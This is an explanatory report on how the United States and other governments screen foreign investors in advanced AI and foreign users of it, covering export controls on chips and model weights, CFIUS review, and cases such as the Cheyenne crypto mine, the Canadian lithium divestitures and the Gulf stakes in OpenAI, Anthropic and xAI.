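# How governments screen foreign investors in advanced AI and foreign users of it

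## What is screened, by whom, and the terms used

Governments screen foreigners who want to own, buy or use advanced artificial intelligence. An official, or a company acting under a legal duty, establishes who the foreign party is and what it would get, and then the government allows the deal, attaches conditions or refuses. In the United States, two bodies do most of the screening. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in American businesses for national security risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian items with possible military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Canada, Britain, the European Union and China also have screening laws, but most of the terms are American, partly because American export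 rules still apply to an item after it leaves the country.

### What a foreigner can obtain

A small foreign stake in an AI company can matter as much as a takeover if it comes with a board seat or access to unpublished technical work. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) therefore cover both deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business and smaller investments that give the investor certain kinds of information, certain rights or a say in substantive decisions.

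A foreigner can also buy chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Chips are physical goods shipped across a border, and a seller can ask where they are going. Once they have arrived, though, the new owner can resell them or let somebody else use them over a network.

That last possibility is a commercial product. A customer rents computing power while the chips stay in the provider's data centre. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this "remote access" as using the chips without receiving any hardware, software or technology. A company in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Malaysia without any chips entering China. BIS long advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, but in November 2026 it issued a rule requiring licences when the capacity is large and the customer's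 headquarters are in China or certain other countries.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture has the working model. Because weights are stored as a file, a holder can copy them at almost no cost, run them on private machines, retrain them, remove safeguards and pass them on. The developer cannot recall them.

Hosted access gives a foreigner much less. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the American order of June 2026 about two models made by the company Anthropic, points out that a user of one of them, Fable, never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The provider can refuse a request, and it can close an account overnight. However, a group of users can still obtain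 some of a model's capability through distillation, in which they ask it a massive number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Whether an answer sent to a foreigner is itself an export is disputed, including in court.

The law on model weights was briefly clearer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. (The EAR does not cover published software or information.) The control also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips subject to American rules, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission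 removed the only list entry written for model weights. The Harvard essay still treats handing over weights as probably a release of technology, which the EAR can control by other means.

### Two legal routes

Investment screening concerns a transaction in a company. Officials examine who is buying, whether the purchase brings control, and what the buyer would learn or be able to decide. They may clear the deal, clear it under a mitigation agreement (a set of binding conditions), or refer it to the president, who can block it. The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies under separate Treasury rules, but that is outbound investment, which is not the subject here.

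Export control applies to an item, and the outcome depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will finally use it (the end user), and for what (the end use). The same server may go freely to a hospital in one country and need a licence for a data centre in another. It may also need one for a data centre across the street from the hospital if the exporter knows that the machines will serve a Chinese customer. As the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so deliberately ignoring the signs gives an exporter little protection.

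On this route, the seller does the first screening. An investor and its target bring their deal to CFIUS, but an exporter has to classify its product, check its customer and work out whether it needs permission. Its starting point is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which sets out what is "subject to the EAR". The phrase covers everything located in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. It also covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive products, any American content is enough. Certain goods made abroad with American technology or software are also covered, even if they contain no American parts.

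BIS has jurisdiction over any item that is subject to the EAR, but that alone does not mean an exporter needs a licence. A licence requirement comes either from the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, read together with the destination, or from a rule about particular users or uses. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and it can still need a licence because of who receives it. BIS can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that a stated transaction now needs a licence.

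An export, in its basic sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is the movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, so a dealer in Dubai who sends American chips to a third country may need U.S. government permission. A transfer (in-country) is a change in the end user or end use of an item that stays in the same foreign country.

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A release can happen through a conversation, or by letting a visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program, so a foreign employee can run a controlled program without a deemed export, but showing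 her the source code may need a licence. If the release happens abroad, to a national of a country other than the one where it takes place, it is a deemed reexport.

Companies can partly avoid these controls by using encryption. A company may store unclassified controlled technology on a foreign server without this counting as an export if it uses end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not deliberately keep the data in a country under an American arms embargo. According to Latham & Watkins' client briefing *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the export takes place only when the company gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means of access, which can be a password.

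A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a stated export, reexport or transfer. How hard it is to get depends on the review policy, which BIS publishes in advance for each kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale with no presumption either way. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still had to apply for a licence and BIS could still refuse, but applications that previously had little chance of approval became worth filing.

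### Who counts as foreign

Rules in American law use different tests for whether a party is foreign. Four matter for the cases: a person's citizenship, a company's place of incorporation, the headquarters of the company at the top of the ownership chain (the ultimate parent), and control by a foreign government. The same party can be foreign under one test but not another.

Take a company incorporated in Singapore. Its parent is a Chinese company with headquarters in Shenzhen, and it employs a Canadian engineer in California.

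Under the EAR, a natural person is foreign unless she is an American citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee or someone with asylum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include tourists, students, airline personnel and diplomats among those who count as foreign. If the engineer is in California on a work visa, she is a foreign person, and releasing controlled technology to her is an export to Canada. Her employer needs a licence only if sending the same technology to Canada would need one. If she has a green card, the deemed export rule does not apply to her, even though she is still a Canadian citizen. Her employer's Chinese parent company makes no difference to either result. The parent begins to matter when she emails the file to a colleague in Singapore, which is an ordinary export to Singapore, and matters more when the colleague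 forwards it to Shenzhen, which is a reexport to China.

The subsidiary is incorporated in Singapore, so it is a foreign person under the EAR, whose definition covers any company not incorporated in the United States. Investment law has a more detailed definition. Under the Treasury Department's *Foreign entity* (2020), a company is a foreign entity if it is organised under foreign law and either has its principal place of business outside the United States or has its shares traded mainly on foreign exchanges. A company is exempt if it can show that Americans ultimately own most of its equity, which the Singapore subsidiary cannot do.

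If the subsidiary sets up a Delaware company to employ the engineer, that company is not a foreign person under the EAR, because it is incorporated in the United States. It is still a foreign person under investment law, because a foreign parent controls it, so CFIUS could review the purchase if it tried to buy into an American AI laboratory.

The headquarters test applies to advanced chips, and the subsidiary's registration in Singapore does not exempt it. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that an exporter needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located. BIS introduced the requirement in November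 2023 and issued the guidance in May 2026 after companies asked whether BIS still enforced it. A chip for the Singapore subsidiary therefore needs a licence, as does a chip for a data centre that the subsidiary runs in, for example, Norway. The requirement covers only destinations outside the United States, so it does not apply to chips that the company buys for its office in California.

Until November 2026, a Singaporean-owned company's location in Singapore did not trigger a licence requirement for the same chip. BIS then added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, but exempted recipients whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. In Singapore, the location of the parent's headquarters can therefore now exempt a buyer from the licence requirement as well as trigger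 one.

The government ownership test depends on who controls the Shenzhen parent, a fact the example does not yet include. If private shareholders control it, the test adds nothing. If the Chinese state does, a purchase that gave the Singapore subsidiary control of an American business would be a "foreign government-controlled transaction", which the CFIUS rules define separately. A government can control a company without holding shares. In one worked example in those rules, reproduced by FindLaw, a foreign state controls a company because the law that established the company lets the state appoint the board. Export rules treat a foreign government mainly as a possible end user. For some encryption products offered over the internet, the seller's precautions include checking whether the requesting address ends in something like ".gov" or ".mil" and making the recipient declare that the software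 is not for a government.

The subsidiary's position could also depend on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and other organisations to which exporters may not send specified items, often any item subject to the EAR, without a licence. Suppose that the Shenzhen parent is on the list and the Singapore subsidiary is not. For years the restrictions applied only to the names on the list, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted affiliate. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security in September 2025, extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed entities, including one in which two listed shareholders hold a quarter each. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended this ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, or later if BIS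 prolonged the suspension. During the suspension an exporter could treat the Singapore subsidiary as unlisted for an ordinary EAR99 product, but an advanced chip for the same subsidiary still needed a licence because its headquarters are in Shenzhen.

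## Screening physical assets: the MineOne mine and Canada's lithium companies

Officials find foreign ownership easiest to judge when the asset is something they can physically inspect. In November 2022 the Canadian government ordered three Chinese companies to sell their stakes in small lithium miners. In May 2024 President Joe Biden ordered MineOne, a company ultimately majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell a cryptocurrency mine near an American missile base. Both cases show governments applying the ordinary tests for foreign ownership, though neither decision depended on AI.

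### The mine in Cheyenne

A cryptocurrency mine is a set of specialised computers that use a great deal of electricity to run calculations around the clock and earn newly issued coins. In June 2022 MineOne bought 12.06 acres for a mine in a business park in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The site is less than a mile from Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses Minuteman III nuclear missiles. *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a research memo for Wyoming's legislators, names the seller as Cheyenne LEADS, a non-profit that handles economic development for the city and its county.

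Under investment law, foreign control of a company counts for more than its registration in Delaware. CleanSpark, which later bought the MineOne land, filed a *Form 8-K* (2024) with securities regulators that lists the owner as MineOne Wyoming Data Center LLC, a Delaware company. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), names as purchasers that company, another Delaware company and two entities in the British Virgin Islands. Chinese nationals ultimately held most of one of these, MineOne Partners Limited.

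Because MineOne had bought land rather than an existing business, CFIUS relied on the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which extended its reviews to real estate close to certain sensitive government sites. Neither the buyer nor the seller told CFIUS about the purchase, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*.

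Microsoft, which runs a data centre next door that has supported the Pentagon, alerted CFIUS in August 2022. Its security team wrote that the location could let the Chinese "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". The New York Times reported this in October 2023, in an article that The Japan Times (2023) also carried. Biden's order mentions only "a public tip". After the tip, the CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals investigated, and MineOne filed only after that.

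Cowboy State Daily's *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners* (2023), which also draws on the Times, reports that federal officials had been tracking the mine for months and that one of them said the government had taken steps to limit any intelligence collection. On 8 May 2024 MineOne agreed to sell both of its Cheyenne sites to CleanSpark, an American bitcoin company. Biden signed his order five days later, 21 months after Microsoft's report. CleanSpark said it had not known that an order was coming.

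### Location and equipment

The order identifies two risks, which it treats as related. The site is close to a strategic missile base, and some of the equipment there is foreign-made and "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities".

The order's wording is conditional because the legal standard is. Biden had to find credible evidence that the owners "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, and that other laws were inadequate to deal with it. He did not have to show that anyone had spied, and the order does not allege that anyone did. The owners' explanation for the site, which Wyoming Public Media (2024) reports at second hand, was that they had a deal with a local power company. That is plausible, since Lower describes a contract with the utility Black Hills Energy for up to 45 megawatts at first and 75 later, and CleanSpark made its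 own purchase conditional on getting the same power. But it does not remove the government's concern, because the site is close to the missiles whatever the owners' reason for choosing it.

MineOne's second site, in the Campstool business park, helps to separate the two risks. It was in the same city, had the same owner and was also meant for bitcoin mining, but the order does not cover it. After the order, the parties split their contract in two because only the sale of the plot near the base needed federal consent. Chinese ownership of a bitcoin mine was evidently not enough to bring a presidential order, which probably depended on the mine's distance from the base.

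The equipment is more puzzling. CleanSpark planned to fill the site near the base with S21 immersion XP machines, which *Bitcoin Mining Operations to Expand in Cheyenne* (Sonntag, 2024) identifies as products of Bitmain, a Chinese manufacturer. The article appeared in August 2024, a month before the sale closed. CFIUS could have objected to the buyer on security grounds but did not. Perhaps officials worried about foreign machines mainly when a foreign owner ran them, or perhaps an order about ownership was the wrong tool for a hardware problem.

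Concern about the hardware continued. In a letter of March 2026 to the commerce secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Bitmain had 90 per cent of the market for bitcoin mining computers. She cited press reports of an investigation into whether someone could control the machines remotely and use them to damage the power grid. According to Blockspace's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain over national security concerns*, Bitmain disclosed in 2017 that code for an anti-theft shutdown function had remained in some devices. The company called this a bug and said it had never finished the feature. If remote control is a real danger, selling the mine to Americans who buy the same brand would do little to reduce it.

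### What the order required

CFIUS often settles a case with a mitigation agreement, but by law it may do so only if it can verify and monitor the terms and expects them to work. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024) says, without explaining why, that no agreement with MineOne would have met that test. It also notes that the parties' conduct can affect what CFIUS thinks necessary, which suggests that the late filing counted against the company. A building's closeness to a base is also hard to fix by contract.

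So the order required both a sale and a clearance of the site:

- MineOne had 90 days to remove its equipment and everything it had built, including underground work, and 120 days to sell the land.
- It lost access to the site at once, both "physical or logical", so its staff could neither walk in nor log in, except as CFIUS judged necessary for carrying out the order.
- It had to name the intended buyer to CFIUS and wait ten business days for an objection. CFIUS could consider whether the buyer was American and whether it had business, family or employment ties to MineOne.
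- It had to certify its compliance every week. American officials could inspect its premises, copy its records, audit its computer systems and interview its staff.

The rule on buyers stops the owners from selling to a friend and carrying on as before. The requirement to clear the site is more unusual, and the revised contract with CleanSpark reflects it by excluding buildings and equipment. CleanSpark paid $11.25 million for the land and the rights attached to it. CleanSpark (2024) announced that the sale had closed on 11 September 2024. That was 121 days after the order, one day past the limit, though the order let CFIUS extend it.

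*Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (Jean, 2024) reports that five days after the closing, CleanSpark's chief executive, Zack Bradford, told state legislators he expected to spend another $40 million to $50 million on infrastructure at the two Cheyenne sites. Some of that presumably went toward replacing what MineOne had to remove.

### Canada's lithium orders

Canada classes lithium, which is used in rechargeable batteries, as a critical mineral. Canada screens foreign investors under the Investment Canada Act. On 2 November 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced final orders under section 25.4(1) of that Act requiring foreign investors to sell their shares in lithium companies. The Government of Canada's statement (2022) names the investors and companies, and BNN Bloomberg reports where the companies had their headquarters.

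| Investor | Company | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Sinomine (Hong Kong) Rare Metals Resources | Power Metals | Vancouver |
| Chengze Lithium International | Lithium Chile | Calgary |
| Zangge Mining Investment (Chengdu) | Ultra Lithium | Vancouver |

Only days earlier the government had announced a new policy, which McCarthy Tétrault's *Government of Canada Orders Divestitures in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2022) describes as stricter scrutiny of state-owned enterprises that invest in critical minerals. Another law firm, Torys (2022), says that until then the government had been likely to approve minority stakes, investments in small or early-stage miners, and investments in companies whose operations were largely abroad. Bennett Jones' *Canadian Government Signals Enhanced Scrutiny of Foreign Investments* says the shift would probably also reach private companies under foreign influence.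 Ottawa had never before blocked a critical minerals investment on security grounds, and it had usually said little about how particular reviews ended.

The investors already held their shares when the policy came out, so they had some cause to feel that the rules had changed on them. China accused Canada of using national security as a pretext and of breaking international commerce and market rules, according to Competition Policy International's *Canada Orders Chinese Firms To Divest Interest From Mineral Investments*. The investors told stock exchanges that they expected no major effect on their performance.

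A more specific objection is that some of the lithium was not in Canada. Canada had jurisdiction over Lithium Chile because the company had its headquarters in Calgary. But a Canadian order cannot control who mines in South America, because the country that holds a deposit grants the mining rights. The order also does not stop Chengze from buying into a different company with a neighbouring deposit. On this view, Canada lost an investor without protecting any Canadian lithium.

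Champagne's only answer in his statement was that Canada would act when investments threatened "our critical minerals supply chains, both at home and abroad". He didn't elaborate, but the argument could be that a shareholder in the parent company may get a say in who finances a mine and who buys its output, and that it may matter little to a Canadian battery maker which country the ore comes from. That is a reasonable case for looking at foreign deposits, but it doesn't show that a stake in this particular small company threatened anyone's supply. Champagne gave no findings about any of the three companies, and said only that the decisions were based on evidence and on advice from minerals specialists and the intelligence services. The American order, by contrast, specifies the lot number, the distance and the concern about the machines.

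### What officials can check

The two cases rest on different criteria. Bitcoin miners can work wherever there is enough power, so the Cheyenne plot was not scarce in a way that mattered to the government, which was concerned with its location and who could get inside. For lithium, the main questions are how scarce the mineral is, how much of the supply one owner would control, and whether buyers could switch to something else. American policy also covers these questions. Lower notes that the president ordered CFIUS in September 2022 to consider supply chains well beyond the defence industry, including access to minerals.

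**Location** is the simplest to check. Anyone with a map can measure how far the Cheyenne site is from the base, and an inspector can stand on the site and see what is visible from there.

Physical access takes more work to check, but it leaves traces such as keys, payrolls and visitor logs. It can also change when the owner doesn't. Bison Blockchain, the American company that first ran MineOne's two sites, says in a lawsuit that by the end of 2022 Chinese nationals and temporary workers had replaced it. An official who read only the purchase documents would have missed that. Remote access is harder to detect than physical access, which is presumably why the order lets officials audit networks as well as buildings.

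Scarcity depends partly on geology. Drilling shows roughly how much lithium a deposit holds and how rich it is, and officials who doubt the result can have a second team drill. Whether lithium will still be scarce in ten years depends on demand, which officials can only forecast.

**Share of supply** is easy to calculate for a mine that is already producing. If a country uses 10,000 tonnes of a mineral a year and one mine sells it 2,000, that mine provides a fifth of the supply, and officials can confirm the figure from sales and shipping records. A company that has not started to produce has no share today, so the government has to guess at its future share. McCarthy Tétrault describes the three Canadian companies as having "actual or potential operations", so the government was probably judging some mines that did not yet exist.

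**Substitutes** determine how much that fifth matters. If a hostile owner cuts off deliveries, the price rises if other sellers can make up the 2,000 tonnes within a few months, but factories stop if those sellers need years to open new mines. Officials can ask manufacturers what else they could use and test whether it works.

Screening these assets is easier because land and mineral deposits stay where they are when their owner changes, whereas the buyer of a computer file may keep a copy after selling it. This is also why a forced sale works fairly well. Once MineOne had cleared and sold its site near the base, it could no longer use the land. A Chinese investor that sells its shares in a lithium company loses the votes that came with them, and the lithium is still there for the next investor to finance.

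Forced sales deprive small miners of a source of money, and Champagne promised to help Canadian companies find other partners. A sale also cannot take back what an investor has already learned, such as a company's drilling results. In Cheyenne, MineOne had owned the site for almost two years before the order. If anybody there recorded signals or movements at the base, the sale did not recover the recordings, although CFIUS could search MineOne's records and question its staff, which gave it some chance of finding out.

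## Foreign investors in American AI companies: the CFIUS review

When a foreigner buys shares in an AI developer, CFIUS looks mainly at the rights that come with them. American law treats a stake with a board seat differently from an equal stake without one, which is why Gulf state funds can hold billions of dollars of shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without any public sign of a review.

### Which investments CFIUS can review

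CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business, whatever the business does. Control means the power to decide important matters, and a minority shareholder can have it. According to Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal site, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with 30 per cent of a company and two seats on its board would almost certainly have control.

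The regulations that took effect in February 2020 call the smaller stakes within CFIUS's reach covered investments. They are possible only in a "TID US business". The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data, and Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered* (2025) explains that the company must be involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of these rights, the first two of which appear in the definition that FindLaw reproduces:

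- access to the company's material non-public technical information
- a seat on the board, a place there as an observer, or the right to nominate somebody
- involvement in substantive decisions about the sensitive part of the business.

The rule covers a stake of any size if it gives the investor certain rights, so a 0.1 per cent stake with a board observer's seat is a covered investment, but a 9 per cent stake with no such rights is not. Financial information such as quarterly accounts does not count as technical information. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from this part of the law, but Gulf investors are not.

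### Filing and the timetable

Most parties who file with CFIUS do so by choice. If CFIUS clears a deal, the parties get a "safe harbor", which means that neither CFIUS nor the president will reopen it unless, for example, the parties misstated something important or broke a condition. Parties who don't file risk having CFIUS review the deal after it closes, as it did with MineOne's in Cheyenne.

Filing is compulsory in two situations. The first is when an American company makes or develops a critical technology that it would need US government authorisation to export to the investor. Under the federal regulations published on eCFR, this applies even if the company plans no export. The same company may have to file for an investor from Abu Dhabi but not for one from Tokyo. The second is when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor (at least 49 per cent of the votes)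 and the investor is buying a substantial interest in a TID business (at least 25 per cent of the votes).

In either situation the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. The penalty for failing to file can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

The parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review itself, or say that it cannot reach a conclusion, in which case the parties may close without a safe harbour. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, 15 more. If CFIUS then refers the deal to the president, he must publicly announce his decision within 15 days.

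The parties can stretch these limits by withdrawing a notice and filing it again, which restarts the clock. Of the 207 notices in CFIUS's annual report for 2025, the parties withdrew 61 and refiled 51 of those (CFIUS 2026). They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because the parties rejected the conditions it proposed.

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, including 140 declarations, and 166 of the filings involved companies with critical technologies. It cleared 92 of the declarations, or 66 per cent, and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. These are counts of filings, so a deal that the parties refiled appears more than once, which affects the ranking of countries. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest when CFIUS counted each deal only once.

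CFIUS cleared 15 of the 2025 notices with mitigation agreements. The conditions it used that year included separate computer networks, limits on who may see certain technology, restrictions on communication between investor and company, and government approval before the investor could acquire more shares or rights. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its member agencies had made 40 site visits. Whether this monitoring is enough depends on the conditions, because an inspector can check a locked server room fairly easily, but it is much harder to check that two executives have not discussed a training method.

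### How CFIUS judges risk, and the Jupiter Systems order

The regulations require a risk analysis that assesses threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is the investor's intent and ability to harm national security. The vulnerability is whatever makes the American business susceptible to such harm. The consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited that vulnerability. A risk normally requires all three. For example, a hostile state that buys a chain of bakeries has the intent to do harm, but the business probably doesn't give it the opportunity.

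The statute adds eleven factors, several of which concern arms production and energy. The four most relevant to an AI developer are American technological leadership, the effect on critical technologies, whether a foreign government controls the deal, and whether the technology could end up in a third country. The eleventh is anything else the president or CFIUS considers appropriate, so the list does not limit them much.

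President Biden's Executive Order 14083 of September 2022 directed CFIUS to consider how a deal would affect American technological leadership in artificial intelligence and other fields. It also directed CFIUS to consider investment trends across an industry, because a series of purchases may matter even when no single one does. The order did not change the legal definition of a covered transaction, which a deal must still meet before these considerations apply.

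Jupiter Systems is an example of the analysis applied to technology. The California company makes equipment for video walls, the large shared displays used in control rooms. Suirui International, a Hong Kong company with a Chinese parent, bought it in 2020. On 11 July 2025 President Trump ordered the owners to sell within 120 days and barred them in the meantime from Jupiter's technical information, computer systems and facilities. The Treasury said it was concerned that somebody could compromise Jupiter's products, which are used at military and critical infrastructure sites.

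So the threat was the Chinese owner, and the vulnerability was that its equipment sat in sensitive rooms. The consequence was presumably that an adversary could see or interfere with what the operators had on their screens. As with MineOne, the government did not need evidence of wrongdoing and published none.

The order came five years after the purchase, so Suirui had plenty of time to copy Jupiter's designs if it wanted to. If the company bought were an AI developer, whose most valuable asset is a file that can be copied, a delay that long could make such an order almost useless.

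CFIUS counts two presidential decisions for 2025 but does not name them. One is Jupiter, and the other is almost certainly Trump's order of 2 January 2026 against HieFo, because CFIUS appears to count decisions by the year in which it received the notice. HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, had paid less than $3 million in 2024 for the chip business of Emcore, an American company whose indium phosphide chips convert between electrical signals and light. The Treasury was concerned about the know-how and about the supply of the chips, and the deal reached the president despite its small size.

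The 2025 figure omits President Biden's January 2025 order against Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel because CFIUS counts by the year it received the notice, which was 2024. Its report separately mentions an unnamed deal that the president prohibited in 2025 and that a new review then allowed under a mitigation agreement. That description fits Nippon Steel's purchase.

CFIUS opened its reviews of Jupiter and HieFo after the deals had closed. It looks for deals that nobody has filed, using tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified sources. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two more cases the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request. The small number of requests could mean that most unfiled deals are harmless or not covered by the law,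 or that the staff can examine only a few of them.

### Does an AI developer have critical technologies?

CFIUS can review an observer's seat at an AI developer only if the developer is a TID business. The obvious way to qualify is through critical technologies. The definition, which CFIUS reprints in its report, consists almost entirely of references to export control lists. It covers arms, certain nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and technologies that the government has controlled as "emerging and foundational" under a 2018 law. It also covers items on the Commerce Control List that the United States controls under multilateral agreements, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. A technology outside these groups is not "critical" in this sense, however important it is.

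The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights to the control list, which would very probably have made the developers of the covered models critical technologies businesses. Since BIS rescinded the rule, weights have had no entry of their own. **Training models with unlisted weights and selling access to them over the internet therefore does not make a company a critical technologies business.** Whether the company keeps the weights on its own servers makes no difference, because the definition depends on what a company develops and not on how it sells it.

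The law was less clear between May 2025 and the rescission, when the entry was still in the regulations but BIS was not enforcing it. A cautious lawyer could have advised that the developers had a critical technology, but it was also arguable that nobody had to file because nobody needed a licence in practice. Most of the large Gulf investments date from this period.

An AI developer usually does more than train models, and any of its other activities could bring it within the definition. If it designs its own advanced chips, it probably develops controlled technology, and if it does certain kinds of military work, it may hold technical data on the munitions list. Renting chips that another company designed is not enough, because the rule covers companies that produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology.

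A company can also be a TID business if it holds certain identifiable data, such as health data, about more than a million people. Users tell chatbots a great deal about their health, so the developer of a popular hosted model probably qualifies. CFIUS could then review an observer's seat at such a developer, but the parties would have no duty to report it, because holding data does not meet the export-licence test for compulsory filing.

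### A 2 per cent stake, without and with an observer

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund wants to buy 2 per cent of an AI developer that is a TID business because of its data. The Business Times' *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* gives Anthropic a value of about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026. If the developer is worth that much, the stake costs $30 billion.

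In the first version of the deal, the fund gets ordinary shares but no board seat, no technical information and no say in decisions beyond its shareholder vote. CFIUS cannot review this purchase, whatever the price and even though the buyer is a state, because the fund has neither control nor any of the listed rights. The regulations, as reproduced on eCFR, give a comparable example. An investor sits on a fund's advisory board, but the seat gives it no control over the fund and no access to, or influence over, the company the fund has invested in. That investor does not have a covered investment.

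In the second version the fund also gets an observer on the developer's board. An observer cannot vote but normally hears the discussion and receives the board's papers. This makes the same 2 per cent stake a covered investment, which CFIUS can review.

Filing is probably still voluntary. The fund's 2 per cent is far below the 25 per cent threshold for government-backed investors, so the parties must file only if the developer has a critical technology that it could not send to the fund without an export authorisation. It quite likely does if it designs advanced chips. Even if filing is voluntary, a careful lawyer would probably recommend a declaration, because CFIUS could otherwise reopen the $30 billion deal later.

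CFIUS would look at who directs the fund and whether they have close links with a country such as China. It would then consider what an observer might hear at board meetings, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, news of a security breach, or a new training method that might save a rival months of work. CFIUS could require the observer to leave during those discussions, insist on approving the individual, or demand notice before the fund buys more shares. The fund could also give up the seat, which would return the deal to its first version.

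Lawyers used to consider it acceptable for a fund to buy shares first and take an observer's seat once CFIUS had cleared it, even when filing was compulsory. LexBlog describes Treasury guidance that reversed this practice, without explaining why. If the shares and the later rights are part of one deal, the parties must file before the first shares change hands.

Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips, disclosed in 2024 that it had notified CFIUS of a planned sale of shares to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras then changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and in March 2025 it announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale.

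### The Gulf stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The largest Gulf investor in the three developers is MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and the Saudi company Humain have also invested.

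| Investor | Developer | Reported investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | 2025 round at a $300 billion valuation; co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026; joined a $65 billion round in May; bought more at the stock market listing in November |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 |
| QIA | Anthropic | Joined rounds of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May 2026 |
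| QIA | xAI | Has a stake |
| Humain | xAI | Put $3 billion into the $20 billion round |

The dollar figures for the rounds are totals for all investors, and fewer details are available about the Gulf investors' shares. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors and put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion after the first day of trading. Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* gives the dates of the Qatari investments but not their size. Humain's xAI shares became about 0.24 per cent of SpaceX after the two companies merged, according to The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*, which cites Bloomberg.

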